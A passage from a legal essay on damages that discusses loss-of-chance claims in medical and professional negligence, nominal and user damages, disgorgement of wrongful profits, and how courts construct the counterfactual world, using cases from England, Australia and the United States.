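Malcolm Gregg's case was harder to describe this way. In 1994 he showed his doctor a lump under his arm, and the doctor negligently told him it was harmless. It was a lymphoma, and his treatment began nine months late. Of 100 such patients, 42 would have survived ten years with prompt treatment, but only 25 after the delay. A court could not have determined which group he was in from any single fact about his body in 1994. Baroness Hale compared Hotson's joint to a coin that had already landed, and accepted that in other cases the doctor snatches the coin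 while it is still in the air.

She nevertheless joined the majority that rejected his claim by three to two in the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). Her main objection was that the new claim could not coexist with the old one. If both applied to a leg worth £100,000, a patient with a 90 per cent chance of keeping it could still claim £100,000, and one with a 20 per cent chance could claim £20,000. Doctors would pay something in nearly every case, with no reduction for the 10 per cent chance that the first patient would have lost the leg anyway. If all awards were proportional, the first patient's would fall to £90,000, and ordinary injury claims would become harder to value and settle. Lord Hoffmann thought that such a large change, with its cost to insurers and the National Health Service, should be left to Parliament.

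Lord Nicholls, dissenting, called the existing law "crude to an extent bordering on arbitrariness". He pointed out that a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60 to 40 per cent can win, while one whose chance falls from 40 per cent to nothing cannot. The contrast is even odder than he suggested, because the likelihood that negligence caused any one death in the first group is only a third. Out of 100 such patients, 60 die, and 20 of those 60 would have lived with proper care.

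Gregg was also still alive, and had outlived most patients in his position. Lord Phillips, the third judge in the majority, thought it unsatisfactory to award damages for a reduced chance of a cure before anyone knew whether Gregg was cured. Baroness Hale suggested a more conventional claim. If median survival for such patients were eight years with prompt treatment and five after a delay, a court could perhaps have awarded Gregg something for the three-year difference, but his lawyers had not offered evidence of it.

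The High Court of Australia's *Tabet v Gett* (2010) concerned a harm that had already happened. Reema Tabet, aged six, was in hospital with headaches and vomiting. Her doctor should have ordered a brain scan on 13 January 1991, but ordered it only after she had a seizure the next day. The scan revealed a tumour, and she was left with severe brain damage. The trial judge calculated her award like this:

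| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damages for all her brain damage | A$6,092,586 |
| Share due to the events of 14 January (25 per cent) | A$1,523,146 |
| Lost chance of avoiding that share (40 per cent) | A$610,000 |

The Court of Appeal refused any award, and added that the chance was at most 15 per cent, which would have been worth about A$228,000. The High Court also refused, for two reasons. The evidence was too weak, since the neurosurgeon asked whether steroids would have prevented the seizure called his answer "absolutely a guess". And a negligence claim requires damage, which in an injury claim means physical harm that the defendant probably caused. *Chaplin* was different because a claim in contract arises as soon as one side breaks its promise, and Hicks had promised a chance.

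Acting Chief Justice Gummow left open whether a lost chance could count as damage in some negligence cases. But Bhatia and Tibballs (2012), in *Legal clarification of “loss of chance of a better outcome” in Australia*, considered that the decision had changed the law on patients' claims in doctors' favour.

### Solicitors and the people on the other side

A solicitor who misses the deadline for a lawsuit with a 40 per cent chance of success can owe the client 40 per cent of what the client would have won. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the English Court of Appeal applied the same approach to negotiations. Solicitors handling a business purchase had not properly warned their client that it lacked protection against liabilities under some old leases. With proper advice, the client might have asked the seller for that protection, and the seller might have agreed.

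The court required the client to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked the seller. Because the seller was not a party to the lawsuit, the client had to show only a real chance that the seller would have agreed, and the court would then value that chance.

Suppose the protection was worth £100,000 and the seller was 40 per cent likely to agree.

| Likelihood that the client would have asked | Award |
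|---|---|
| 45 per cent | Nothing |
| 55 per cent | £40,000 |
| 95 per cent | £40,000 |

Applying both likelihoods in the second row would give £22,000. The court doesn't do this, because once it finds that the client would probably have asked, it treats that as certain.

The UK Supreme Court confirmed the split in *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), calling it a "clear and common-sense dividing line", as Mondaq's *Supreme Court considers loss of chance in professional negligence claim* reports. Mr Perry was a retired miner with vibration white finger, a condition that weakens the grip. Under a compensation scheme, miners who could no longer do tasks such as gardening and DIY without help could claim a services award. Mr Perry's solicitors settled his case without properly advising him about this award.

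The trial judge heard evidence about what Perry could still do and found that he would not have made an honest claim for the award. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the Court of Appeal reversed this finding and gave him £14,556.15 for the lost chance. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. Whether Perry could have made an honest claim depended on the condition of his hands and on his conduct, which a court could try like any other fact.

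Lord Hoffmann called the split "apparently arbitrary" in *Gregg* and put it down to policy. The usual defence is that claimants can give evidence about what they would have done, whereas the person on the other side of an abandoned deal may be unavailable or have no reason to help. That defence is weaker if the seller is willing to testify, but the court will still value what the seller would have done as a chance.

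### Whether a chance is something one can lose

A lawyer who destroys a 40 per cent chance of winning a lawsuit pays damages, but a doctor who destroys a 40 per cent chance of being cured pays nothing. Baroness Hale explained this seemingly strange difference with an argument from the legal scholar Tony Weir that a chance of money is much the same kind of thing as money, whereas a chance of keeping a leg is nothing like a leg. People buy and sell speculative shares, for example, and they could sell a lottery ticket before the draw.

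A chance of recovery has value before the outcome is known, because patients pay to improve it even though they can't sell it. In *Matsuyama*, the court quoted Wyoming judges who pointed out that Americans spend much of their health budget on better odds.

A lost chance is harder to value once the outcome is known. If a thief burns a lottery ticket before the draw and its number then loses, the owner has lost only the opportunity to sell it. A patient who recovers fully despite a delay is in a similar position, apart from any extra treatment and worry. This suggests that a lost chance of a cure is mainly a way to estimate a loss when nobody can find out whether it happened. On that view, Lord Phillips was right to want to wait for the outcome in Gregg's case, but this reasoning does not justify rejecting a claim by a family whose relative has died.

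### Whether the past was already settled

Lord Hoffmann's deeper reason for rejecting Gregg's claim was that everything in nature has a cause, even if nobody knows what it is. In 1994 Gregg's cancer was either curable or not, as Hotson's joint had been. The Supreme Court of Canada had taken the same view in *Laferrière v Lawson* (1991), where a doctor did not tell a woman she had breast cancer and she learned of it four years later. Justice Gonthier refused to treat a disease like a lottery. Hoffmann added that the law treats people as having free will, which may help to explain why courts value a chance that depends on another person's choice.

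However, courts do value natural chances when they assess future loss. If a negligent driver causes a head injury that brings a 20 per cent risk of epilepsy, the award includes something for the risk, although on Hoffmann's view the victim either will develop epilepsy or won't. His answer was that the driver has already caused an injury, and the chance affects only the size of the award. This explains where courts draw the line, but not why ignorance should defeat a claim when the claimant can't prove that the defendant caused an injury, yet only reduce the award once that is proved.

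Lord Nicholls tried to allow Gregg's claim without disturbing *Hotson*. He thought courts should compensate for a lost chance only where, even with the patient's condition established as well as possible, doctors could not say what treatment would have done. Lord Hoffmann replied that Hotson deserved more sympathy, if anything, because the hospital's failure to examine him was the reason nobody knew how many blood vessels had survived. Hoffmann seems right that the two cases can't easily be separated. But extending Nicholls's approach to Hotson would be risky, because it could then apply to any disputed fact. A judge who was 40 per cent sure that a driver had gone through a red light might have to award 40 per cent of the damages.

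### When doctors repeat the same error

The all-or-nothing rule looks worst when a hospital makes the same mistake many times. In the table, a hospital's error removes any chance of a cure for 200 patients, 100 of whom each had a 40 per cent chance and 100 of whom each had a 60 per cent chance. Each death is valued at £100,000 in damages.

| Patients' chance before the error | Harm caused | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional awards for everyone | Proportional awards only below 50 per cent |
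|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | £4 million | Nothing | £4 million | £4 million |
| 60 per cent | £6 million | £10 million | £6 million | £10 million |
| Both groups | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million | £14 million |

The all-or-nothing rule happens to produce the right total here, but a clinic that saw only the first group would pay nothing for 40 avoidable deaths. King proposed proportional awards for everyone, which would make the hospital pay for exactly the harm it does in each group. Each family in the second group would then receive £40,000 less.

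Massachusetts practice is closer to the last column. Under the state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, jurors consider a lost chance only if they have decided that the negligence did not cause the death. Families of patients who had good odds of survival can therefore still recover in full, and the hospital pays £4 million more than the harm it caused. The arithmetic, at least, supports Baroness Hale's fear about combining the two claims.

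It is uncertain how much liability for lost chances would change doctors' behaviour. Lady Hale thought that doctors act mainly from professional duty and concern for their patients. Lord Nicholls, who disagreed with her about liability, saw no reason to expect that it would make doctors order needless tests. If both are right, the deterrence argument for proportional awards is weak, and so is the objection that they would encourage defensive medicine. The case for proportional awards then rests mostly on fairness to patients.

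### Asbestos fibres and unidentified pills

English judges had already made one exception to the usual test, for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos. Medical evidence suggested that a single fibre had probably started each cancer, and no one could tell which employer was responsible for that fibre. Under the usual test no employer would have been liable, but the House of Lords held each of them liable for increasing the risk.

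In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so a worker with the disease can recover full damages from any one of the employers.

The Supreme Court of California had used a similar idea in *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had developed cancer because their mothers took DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, and decades later they could not find out which company had made the pills. If a claimant sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, the court allowed her to recover from each in proportion to its share, unless the company proved that it could not have made her mother's pills. Suppose a company sold 20 per cent of the DES, and 100 women each suffered a loss of $1 million. The company probably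 injured about 20 of them. If it pays each of the 100 women $200,000, it pays $20 million in total, which is about the loss its pills caused.

The same arithmetic supports proportional awards for patients. But in *Fairchild* and *Sindell* the defendants as a group had caused the harm, and without a special rule each could have escaped liability by blaming the others. In *Gregg* the other possible cause was the disease itself. The House of Lords had refused to relax the causation rules for such a case in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), where a premature baby went blind after a junior doctor gave him too much oxygen, but several conditions common in premature babies could also have caused the blindness. The distinction is slightly less clear in *Barker*, because the worker had been self-employed for part of the time and had exposed himself to some of the asbestos.

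### How American states divide

Wagner and Meyer counted the states as of 11 November 2019, and compared their results with an earlier survey published in 2015.

| Position on lost chances in medicine | Earlier survey | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 24 | 29 |
| Rejected | 17 | 15 |
| Deferred | 4 | 4 |
| Not yet addressed | 5 | 2 |

The number of adopters probably overstates the agreement. Some of these states allow full damages on weaker proof of causation, and others award a proportion of them. Wagner and Meyer also list Mississippi as an adopter because of a 2019 decision, but JURIST's *Mississippi Supreme Court declines to overturn loss-of-a-chance framework for medical malpractice cases* (2019) reports that the court refused to award damages in proportion to a reduced chance. It kept a rule, also called loss of chance, under which the patient must have had a reasonable probability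 of substantial improvement. In Mississippi that means a better than even chance, so a patient with a 40 per cent chance recovers no damages.

Maryland is among the firmest opponents of the lost chance doctrine. Its highest court considered both versions in *Fennell v Southern Maryland Hospital Center* (1990) and adopted neither. *Highest Case Note from Write-On 2023* (2023) discusses *Wadsworth v Sharma* (2022), in which the same court again refused to allow a wrongful death claim for a patient whose chance of survival had been below 50 per cent. Aziz (2026) reports that Maryland still rejects the doctrine.

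## Remedies for wrongs that cause no loss, and the disputes since 2000

Maryland's courts reject claims from families who cannot prove that a doctor's negligence affected the outcome. Yet some other claimants win even though everyone agrees that the wrong left them no worse off. A court may award them a token sum, a fee for the permission the defendant never bought, or the defendant's profit from the wrong.

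Some wrongs, such as trespass to land, false imprisonment and breach of contract, can give rise to a claim even if they harm nobody. A negligence claim requires damage, so a careless driver who misses everybody owes nothing.

### A refused vote and a mobile home

In *Ashby v White* (1703), an election official in Aylesbury refused to let Matthew Ashby vote. The candidates Ashby supported won anyway. A jury gave him £5, but three of the four judges of the Queen's Bench rejected his claim. Chief Justice Holt dissented, reasoning that a right must come with a remedy and that a man can sue over a cuff on the ear even if it costs him nothing. The House of Lords agreed with Holt. Today a court that finds a wrong but no loss usually awards nominal damages, a token sum such as £1 or $1.

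In the Wisconsin case *Jacque v Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company delivering a mobile home to a neighbour of Harvey and Lois Jacque asked to cross the Jacques' field because the road was deep in snow. They refused repeatedly, but the company hauled the home across anyway, without damaging the land. A jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, which punish the defendant. The trial judge struck out the punitive damages because Wisconsin courts had allowed them only on top of compensation for a loss. The state's highest court restored the $100,000 award.

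A property rule, in Calabresi and Melamed's sense, protected the Jacques' right to refuse. The company could have overridden that right by paying $1 if the court had awarded nothing more.

### Prisoners whom the state would have detained anyway

Between April 2006 and September 2008, the UK Home Secretary applied an unpublished policy of refusing release to almost all foreign prisoners awaiting deportation, although the published policy still contained a presumption in favour of release. Officials detained Walumba Lumba, who had served a sentence for wounding, and Kadian Mighty, who had served one for a drug offence. In the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), six of the nine judges held that this was false imprisonment. But each man received only £1 in damages, because the Home Secretary would lawfully have detained them both anyway.

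The other three judges thought that, for the same reason, the men had no claim at all. Three of the six who found a wrong would have awarded more than £1. Only Lords Dyson, Collins and Kerr therefore supported both parts of the result. On their approach, a court ignores the comparison world when it decides whether the detention was a wrong, and consults it when it sets the damages. (Lumba's separate complaint, that almost 56 months was too long to hold anyone for deportation, went back to the High Court.)

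The judges also considered vindicatory damages, an extra sum that marks the importance of a right without punishing the defendant. The Privy Council had approved such awards for breaches of the constitution of Trinidad and Tobago. In his leading judgment for the UK Supreme Court, Lord Dyson called them an "unruly horse". He reasoned that if these men received such an award, anyone whom a state official wrongly hit or locked up could receive one too, and he saw no obvious reason to limit the awards to those torts or to claims against the state. He thought nominal damages, a formal declaration and, in suitable cases, punitive damages were enough. All nine judges refused punitive damages in this case.

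The High Court of Australia reached a similar result in *Lewis v Australian Capital Territory* (2020). Mr Lewis spent 82 days in prison after a board cancelled his weekend detention without giving him a fair hearing. He received only nominal damages because a lawful decision would also have put him in prison, as he had repeatedly missed his weekend detention.

By contrast, someone who uses another person's parking space for 82 days owes a fee even if the space would have stood empty. In *Lewis*, Justice Edelman distinguished such cases, reasoning that a prisoner does not lose, and the jailer does not gain, a valuable chance to sell permission. Steel, in *Damages without Loss* (2023), considers the two approaches inconsistent. A better distinction may be that the owner would otherwise have kept the space to themselves, whereas Lewis would have been lawfully imprisoned for the same 82 days.

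### A fee for a permission nobody gave

Lord Shaw explained the property rule in *Watson, Laidlaw v Pott* (1914) with the example of a horse. If someone takes the horse from a stable without permission and returns it unharmed, perhaps even improved by the exercise, the owner can still charge for the ride. Lawyers call this award user damages.

In *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974), Justice Brightman extended the idea to a broken promise. An earlier owner of some land had promised the neighbouring estate control over its layout, and the promise bound later owners. Developers then built 14 houses there without the estate's approval. The houses did not reduce the estate's value. Justice Brightman refused to order the demolition of homes that people needed, but thought the developers should pay something. He asked what the estate could reasonably have charged to release them from the promise,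 and settled on 5 per cent of their expected £50,000 profit, or £2,500.

The estate would have refused to sell a release, so the hypothetical sale would not have happened even without the wrong. The facts do not determine its price either. The developers could have paid anything up to £50,000 without losing money on the houses, and the estate would have lost no money by agreeing, so a judge who picks 5 per cent is deciding what share of the profit is fair.

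Claimants later asked for such fees because they could not easily prove an ordinary loss. Karen Morris-Garner sold her half of One Step, a company that supported young people leaving care, for £3.15 million and promised not to compete with it for three years. She and her partner ran a rival company in breach of that promise and later sold it for £12.8 million. The lower courts let One Step claim a hypothetical release fee.

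The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *Morris-Garner v One Step* (2018) and sent the case back to the trial judge. Lord Reed limited these fees, which he called negotiating damages, to breaches that take away something like an asset, such as control over the use of land or of confidential information. One Step's loss was the business its rival had taken, which a court had to estimate as best it could. Lord Reed still described the fees as compensation for a loss, though not a loss in the traditional sense.

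### The spy's memoirs and the fiduciary's profits

George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had promised in 1944 not to reveal official information. In 1990, while he was a fugitive in Moscow, a British publisher brought out his memoirs. The information in them was no longer secret, so the government could not prove any loss. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords held by four to one that the government could take the roughly £90,000 that the publisher still owed him. Lord Nicholls said that courts should award a defendant's profits only when the usual remedies are inadequate, and suggested asking whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in stopping the defendant from profiting.

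Courts are much more willing to make fiduciaries give up profits. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or company director, who owes loyalty to another person. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord King made him hand over the profits from the new lease, even though the child could not have had it. He feared that trustees would otherwise seldom renew leases for the people they were supposed to serve.

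The UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) tested this strictness with larger sums. A wealthy Georgian businessman had died in 2008, leaving assets hidden around the world. Irakli Rukhadze and two colleagues worked for firms that were helping the family to recover the assets and negotiating a contract for the work. The three men disparaged one of the firms and its owner to the family, resigned in 2011, took the work for themselves and made $179 million. The trial judge let them keep 25 per cent for their work and skill, which left them about $134 million to pay.

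They asked the court to adopt a but-for test, under which fiduciaries could keep any profit they would have made without a breach, for example by resigning earlier. All seven judges dismissed the appeal but disagreed on why.

| Judgment | Can a fiduciary keep a profit they would have made anyway? |
|---|---|
| Lord Briggs, with three others | No. The profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary receives it, and a but-for test would weaken the deterrent |
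| Lord Leggatt | Yes, but without their breaches these men would have made no profit |
| Lord Burrows | No. A court should not consider profits they might have made lawfully |
| Lady Rose | No. Any change of this size is for Parliament |

Lord Leggatt based his answer on symmetry. A defendant does not compensate a claimant for a loss that would have happened anyway, and he saw no better reason to make a defendant surrender a profit that they would have made anyway. (He did not let fiduciaries imagine that they had asked for permission, because in his comparison world the only change is that the disloyal dealing does not happen.)

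In his UK Supreme Court judgment, Leggatt gave examples of courts reasoning this way. In *Warman v Dwyer* (1995), an Australian employee diverted a distribution contract to his own company. His employer would probably have kept the contract for only another year, but the court took two years of the employee's profits. The second year covered the lasting benefit of the staff and contacts he had taken. In the Singapore case *UVJ v UVH* (2020), three brothers improperly used an estate's shares to vote for their own pay as directors. The estate held so few shares that the votes would have passed without them, so the brothers kept the pay.

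The approaches can lead to very different awards, as *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005) shows. Mr Al-Saraj persuaded two sisters to buy a hotel with him and agreed to split any resale profit equally. He claimed he was contributing £500,000 in cash, but most of that contribution was imaginary, and the figure included a secret commission of £369,000 from the seller. If he had told the truth, the sisters would still have bought the hotel but would have given him a smaller share. Suppose the resale profit was £2 million and his honest share would have been 30 per cent.

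| Basis of award | He pays |
|---|---|
| The sisters' loss (50 per cent less 30 per cent of the profit) | £400,000 |
| His whole share of the resale profit, as the Court of Appeal ordered | £1 million |
| Only the secret commission, which Lord Leggatt thought probably right | £369,000 |

The £1 million includes £600,000 that he would have received as an honest partner. The best argument for taking that £600,000 as well is deterrence. If he could lose only the extra £400,000, he would be no worse off if the sisters discovered the deceit, and would profit if they didn't.

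Deterrence is harder to reconcile with the 25 per cent allowance that Rukhadze and his colleagues kept despite acting in bad faith. Lord Briggs thought that the uncertain size of such allowances adds to the deterrent. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note on the case, finds this unconvincing and criticises the basis for the allowances as still opaque. Lord Burrows would not normally grant one where the breach was deliberate. Wilde, in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule*, also questions the court's approach and, at least in part, the outcome.

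### Penny stocks, a cave and an egg washer

In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered whether someone who defrauds investors can keep the proceeds if the investors lost no money. Ongkaruck Sripetch and others had bought cheap shares, promoted them and sold when the price rose, in schemes involving at least 20 companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, sought disgorgement of more than $4.1 million of his gains. Sripetch argued that the SEC had not shown that his schemes cost investors any money. According to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court backs SEC in fight over ‘disgorgement’ power* (2026), he had to repay over $3 million.

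All nine justices rejected his argument. Justice Gorsuch explained that damages start from the claimant's loss, whereas disgorgement starts from the defendant's gain and requires only that the defendant invaded a right that the law protects. He relied on older cases, including these:

| Case | What the defendant did | Effect on the owner | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Edwards v Lee's Administrator* (1936) | Charged tourists to see a cave, a third of which lay under a neighbour's land | None, as the neighbour could not reach the cave | A third of the profits |
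| *Raven Red Ash Coal v Ball* (1946) | Carried coal from other land over a railway it could use only for one tract | Occasional waits while carts passed | $500 |
| *Olwell v Nye & Nissen* (1946) | Used a stored egg-washing machine without permission | None, as he had no use for it then | $900 |

Sripetch also argued that the remedy was supposed to restore the status quo. Gorsuch answered that when a defendant gains and the victim loses nothing, a court must choose between "two status quos". It can return the defendant to where he was, or leave the victim where she is and let the defendant keep the money. Courts have traditionally returned the defendant to where he was.

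To return the defendant to where he was, a court still has to imagine what he would have done without the wrong. *Linking Gains to Wrongs* (2022) explains how the judges in *Olwell* calculated the gain. Washing the eggs by hand would have cost $10 a week for 156 weeks, or $1,560, and the judges reduced this to the $900 the owner had claimed. But the company might have rented the machine. If the rent was $2 a week, the wrong saved it only $312. The article argues that the facts about causation don't determine which alternative to use, and that the court has to decide which is appropriate.

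The US Supreme Court also left open who should get the money. *Liu v SEC* (2020) normally requires it to go to the wronged investors, but the SEC argued that a later statute lets the government keep it. Either answer is awkward if the investors lost nothing, because paying them makes them richer than they would have been without the fraud, and paying the Treasury looks like a fine. Justice Thomas added that a defendant facing disgorgement should have a right to a jury.

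### Getting into court without a loss

Private claimants in American federal courts must first have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked the files of 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent 1,853 of those files to businesses. The US Supreme Court held by five to four that only the people whose files had been sent could claim damages for the false marking. Justice Kavanaugh compared the unsent files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer.

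Three months earlier, in *Uzuegbunam v Preczewski* (2021), the same court had let a student sue for nominal damages alone. Officials at a Georgia college had stopped him from speaking about his religion on campus, and the college changed its policy after he sued. Eight justices held that a dollar would be a real remedy for what had already happened. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought such claims would have judges giving advice instead of deciding disputes.

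The two decisions are consistent, because the officials had silenced the student, while nobody outside TransUnion had seen the other 6,332 files. A token award can remedy an injury, but a plaintiff who asks for one must still show an injury. Ashby could probably still sue today, since the official stopped him from voting.

The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem under a statute in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without their consent. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion. The Court of Appeal had thought that every user lost something valuable, the right to control their data. The Supreme Court held that the Data Protection Act 1998 required proof of material damage or distress, so Lloyd could not claim a uniform sum without showing how Google had affected each person. But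 victims of phone hacking by Mirror newspapers had recovered damages for loss of control in *Gulati v MGN* (2015), because they sued for misuse of private information.

### Whether these awards are compensation

English judges usually describe user damages, negotiating damages and similar sums as compensation, but scholars dispute this. Steel gives the example of a surgeon who, by innocent mistake, operates on a patient's leg without consent and greatly improves it. The patient is better off but would probably receive substantial damages.

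Lord Burrows has argued in his academic work that a careful account of loss can explain all or most of these awards. On this view, the patient lost the chance to say no, and the estate in *Wrotham Park* lost the chance to bargain. Steel objects that a patient who said no, but whose refusal the hospital failed to record, would surely recover as well, although that patient did have the chance to decide. One could answer that the real loss is having one's decisions ignored, but that makes the size of the awards puzzling. Someone who borrows a fine office chair owes more than someone who borrows a creaky one, although both ignored the owner's wishes equally.

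Steel's strongest test is whether damages depend on what would have happened without the wrong. Someone who uses a chair without permission must pay even if they prove that somebody else would otherwise have done the same, whereas a worker who would have lost their earnings anyway recovers nothing for them. This is good evidence that user damages do not depend on a loss in the ordinary sense, but it is less decisive because courts also ignore other people's wrongs in some injury cases, such as *Baker v Willoughby*.

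In *Torts and Rights* (2007), Robert Stevens argued instead that damages first provide a substitute for the right that the defendant infringed, and that compensation for any further loss is a separate matter. This easily explains the parking fee and the surgeon. It is harder to reconcile with *Lumba*, since liberty is presumably worth more than £1, though Stevens could say that the decision was wrong. Steel also objects that the owner of a borrowed chair still has every right they had before, so it is unclear what the money replaces.

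A third group, including Eric Descheemaeker, accepts that courts make awards without loss but thinks they should stop, because such awards are inconsistent with a law of damages built around loss. Steel replies that different duties have different purposes. A duty not to cause someone financial loss requires only compensation for any loss that occurs. But suppose a builder supplies a leaking swimming pool, and a flood would have destroyed a sound one. The customer is better off because of the breach but can probably still claim the cost of repair, because the builder promised a working pool and can still help to provide one.

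Steel proposes that damages in the chair and surgeon cases respond to interference with a person's choices, even if the interference would have happened anyway. Damages should be larger for more important choices, and the market price is a simple way to value many of them. On this theory, it is again hard to see why Lumba and Lewis received almost nothing. Steel admits that the deeper justification remains somewhat unclear, and he is unsure what a court should award if the owner of the chair would gladly have lent it for free.

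## What the wrongdoer would have done instead

To measure a loss, a court has to imagine that the wrong had not happened, so it must assume the wrongdoer did something else. Someone who used a neighbour's chair without permission might otherwise have asked for it, bought one or stayed standing. Which alternative the court chooses can change the award a great deal.

Suppose a driver doing 40 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit hits a pedestrian and causes £100,000 of harm. The pedestrian would have stepped in front of the car whatever its speed. At 30 mph, a careful speed, the car would have caused £40,000 of harm, and at 20 mph, £10,000. The driver normally drives down this street at 20 mph but was late that day.

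| What the court puts in place of the wrong | Imagined speed | Harm in the comparison world | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would in fact have happened | 20 mph | £10,000 | £90,000 |
| The smallest change that makes the conduct lawful | 30 mph | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| The least the duty required | 30 mph | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| No harmful conduct at all | No collision | None | £100,000 |

The first answer depends on this driver's habits. A driver who always drives at exactly the limit would owe £60,000, which is £30,000 less than the normally cautious driver owes for the same collision. Neither can claim that they would have driven at 50 mph instead, because courts usually leave out other wrongs when they work out what would otherwise have happened, as in *Baker v Willoughby*.

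Lord Leggatt proposed the second answer in *Rukhadze* (2025). He thought a court should imagine the defendant's conduct changed only as far as the duty requires. If a driver did 40 mph in a 30 mph zone, the court would imagine them driving at 30 mph, not 29. No other judge joined him on this point, and the case concerned a fiduciary's profits, not a claimant's loss.

### Removing the wrong or replacing it

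In 1961 the legal scholar Glanville Williams argued that a court should remove the wrong from the facts without inventing others to replace it, however likely they were. Teng replies that this is impossible, because a person who doesn't take the train to London must do something else. Even imagining the speeding driver at a legal speed replaces one kind of driving with another.

Perry discusses an example of Joel Feinberg's that supports Teng. A doctor treats a patient negligently and improves his condition, but by less than proper treatment would have. If a court compares his condition with what it would have been without any treatment, he seems to have gained from seeing her. A loss appears only if the court compares it with what proper treatment would have achieved.

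In 2003 the University of San Diego held a conference on what compensatory damages compensate (*Introduction* to the published papers, 2003). In *For What Must We Pay?*, Moore (2003) described the view that people are responsible for the bad states of affairs that would not have existed without their actions. Moore criticized defining causation by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Fumerton replied that courts will almost certainly still need such comparisons to decide whether someone was harmed.

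In *Baselines and Compensation* (2003), the philosopher Kamm considered which alternatives should count, and examined an idea from Katz's *What to Compensate?* (2003) that people who bring about a result by improper means are not liable for it if they could have brought it about properly. Kamm thought this went too far. She imagined a driver choosing between two roads. On the first, the car will push a man called Joe into the sea, where he will drown. On the second, the driver will hit a tree and be badly injured, and Joe will drown anyway.

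Kamm thought the driver could take the first road, but only because Joe would in fact drown whichever road the driver took. It would not be enough that, with more effort earlier, the driver might have had a lawful way to reach the same outcome. Damages claims raise the same issue, because there are often many things a defendant could lawfully have done but would not have done.

Kamm also suggested a limit on comparisons with what would have happened. If a taxi crash keeps a passenger off a doomed plane, the driver should get credit for saving the passenger's life only if the coming plane crash helps explain the taxi crash, as when someone hits the taxi on purpose to save the passenger. This gives a sensible answer in the taxi case, but as a general rule for damages it would seem to overturn *Jobling*, where the spinal disease had nothing to do with the fall at work.

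### Harm the defendant was free to cause

The law permits people to do a good deal of harm. Holmes gave the example of someone who opens a shop in a village that can support only one, intending to ruin the widow who already runs a shop there. He called such harm privileged. Yelderman (2020), in *Damages for Privileged Harm*, asks whether a court should deduct privileged harm from the damages when the defendant has also done something unlawful.

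Suppose honest competition from a newcomer would have cost a widow £15,000 a year, but the newcomer also spreads lies about her goods and she loses £20,000 instead. Her loss is £5,000 measured against honest competition and £20,000 measured against no harmful conduct at all.

American courts often deduct the part of the harm that the defendant could lawfully have caused. In *Jenkins v Pennsylvania Railroad* (1902), a New Jersey homeowner complained that a railway's careless firing of its engines had filled his house with smoke. Careful firing would also have produced some smoke, and the railway owed nothing for that. Neither side could separate the smoke caused by carelessness from the rest, so the court let the jury make its best estimate.

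In *Carey v Piphus* (1978), a Chicago school suspended a pupil without a proper hearing after the principal saw him smoking what looked like marijuana. The US Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for the suspension itself if a fair hearing would have led to the same result. The court in *Lumba* reasoned similarly about detention. Since *Carey*, many dismissed public employees have lost awards of back pay because their employers could have dismissed them properly.

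The Supreme Court of Utah refused to follow *Carey* in *Piacitelli v Southern Utah State College* (1981). A state college had dismissed an employee without the procedure his contract promised. The court held that the college owed him back pay until it had substantially carried out that procedure, even if it had good grounds for dismissal. The court reasoned that otherwise an employer with enough evidence could ignore the procedure at no cost.

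Yelderman finds the contrast surprising, because a broken contract led to a stronger remedy than a breach of the Constitution. A middle course is to award pay for the time the proper procedure would have taken. If the procedure takes six weeks and the college completes it only after a year, the employee has lost six weeks' pay even if dismissal was certain. The employee would receive a year's pay under Utah's rule, and nothing under a deduction that ignored how long the procedure takes.

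A patent owner who claims lost sales must subtract the sales that the infringer would have taken from it with a product outside the patent. Jazz Photo refilled and resold Fuji's used disposable cameras. At the time, this was lawful only if Fuji had first sold the cameras in the United States, and 90 per cent of those Jazz Photo used came from other markets. Jazz Photo lost on liability but argued that, without the infringement, it would have bought only cameras first sold in the United States. That argument defeated Fuji's claim for lost profits.

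At other times courts have hardly considered the issue. In *Bigelow*, the cinema case, Justice Frankfurter pointed out in dissent that each distributor could lawfully have favoured its own cinemas without conspiring with the others. The majority nevertheless upheld the award.

Yelderman connects the choice with whether damages should work as a price or a sanction. Suppose a railway's lawful smoke does £80 of damage a day, careless firing raises this to £100, and careful firing costs £10 a day. If the neighbours always sue, the railway will still take care when the £80 is deducted, because it would rather spend £10 than pay £20. But if they recover for only one day in four, carelessness costs the railway an average of £5 a day with the deduction and £25 without it. Refusing the deduction then gives the railway a reason to take care, much as punitive damages would. It also pays the neighbours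 for smoke they would have had to put up with anyway.

### Pruned trees and a gambler

English courts have sometimes asked what the defendant would have done, even when that was more than the law required. In *Robbins v Bexley* (2013), a council negligently failed to prune poplar trees whose roots damaged a house. In earlier years it had cut back the crowns further than its duty required. The court found that if the council had pruned the trees again, it would have cut them back just as far.

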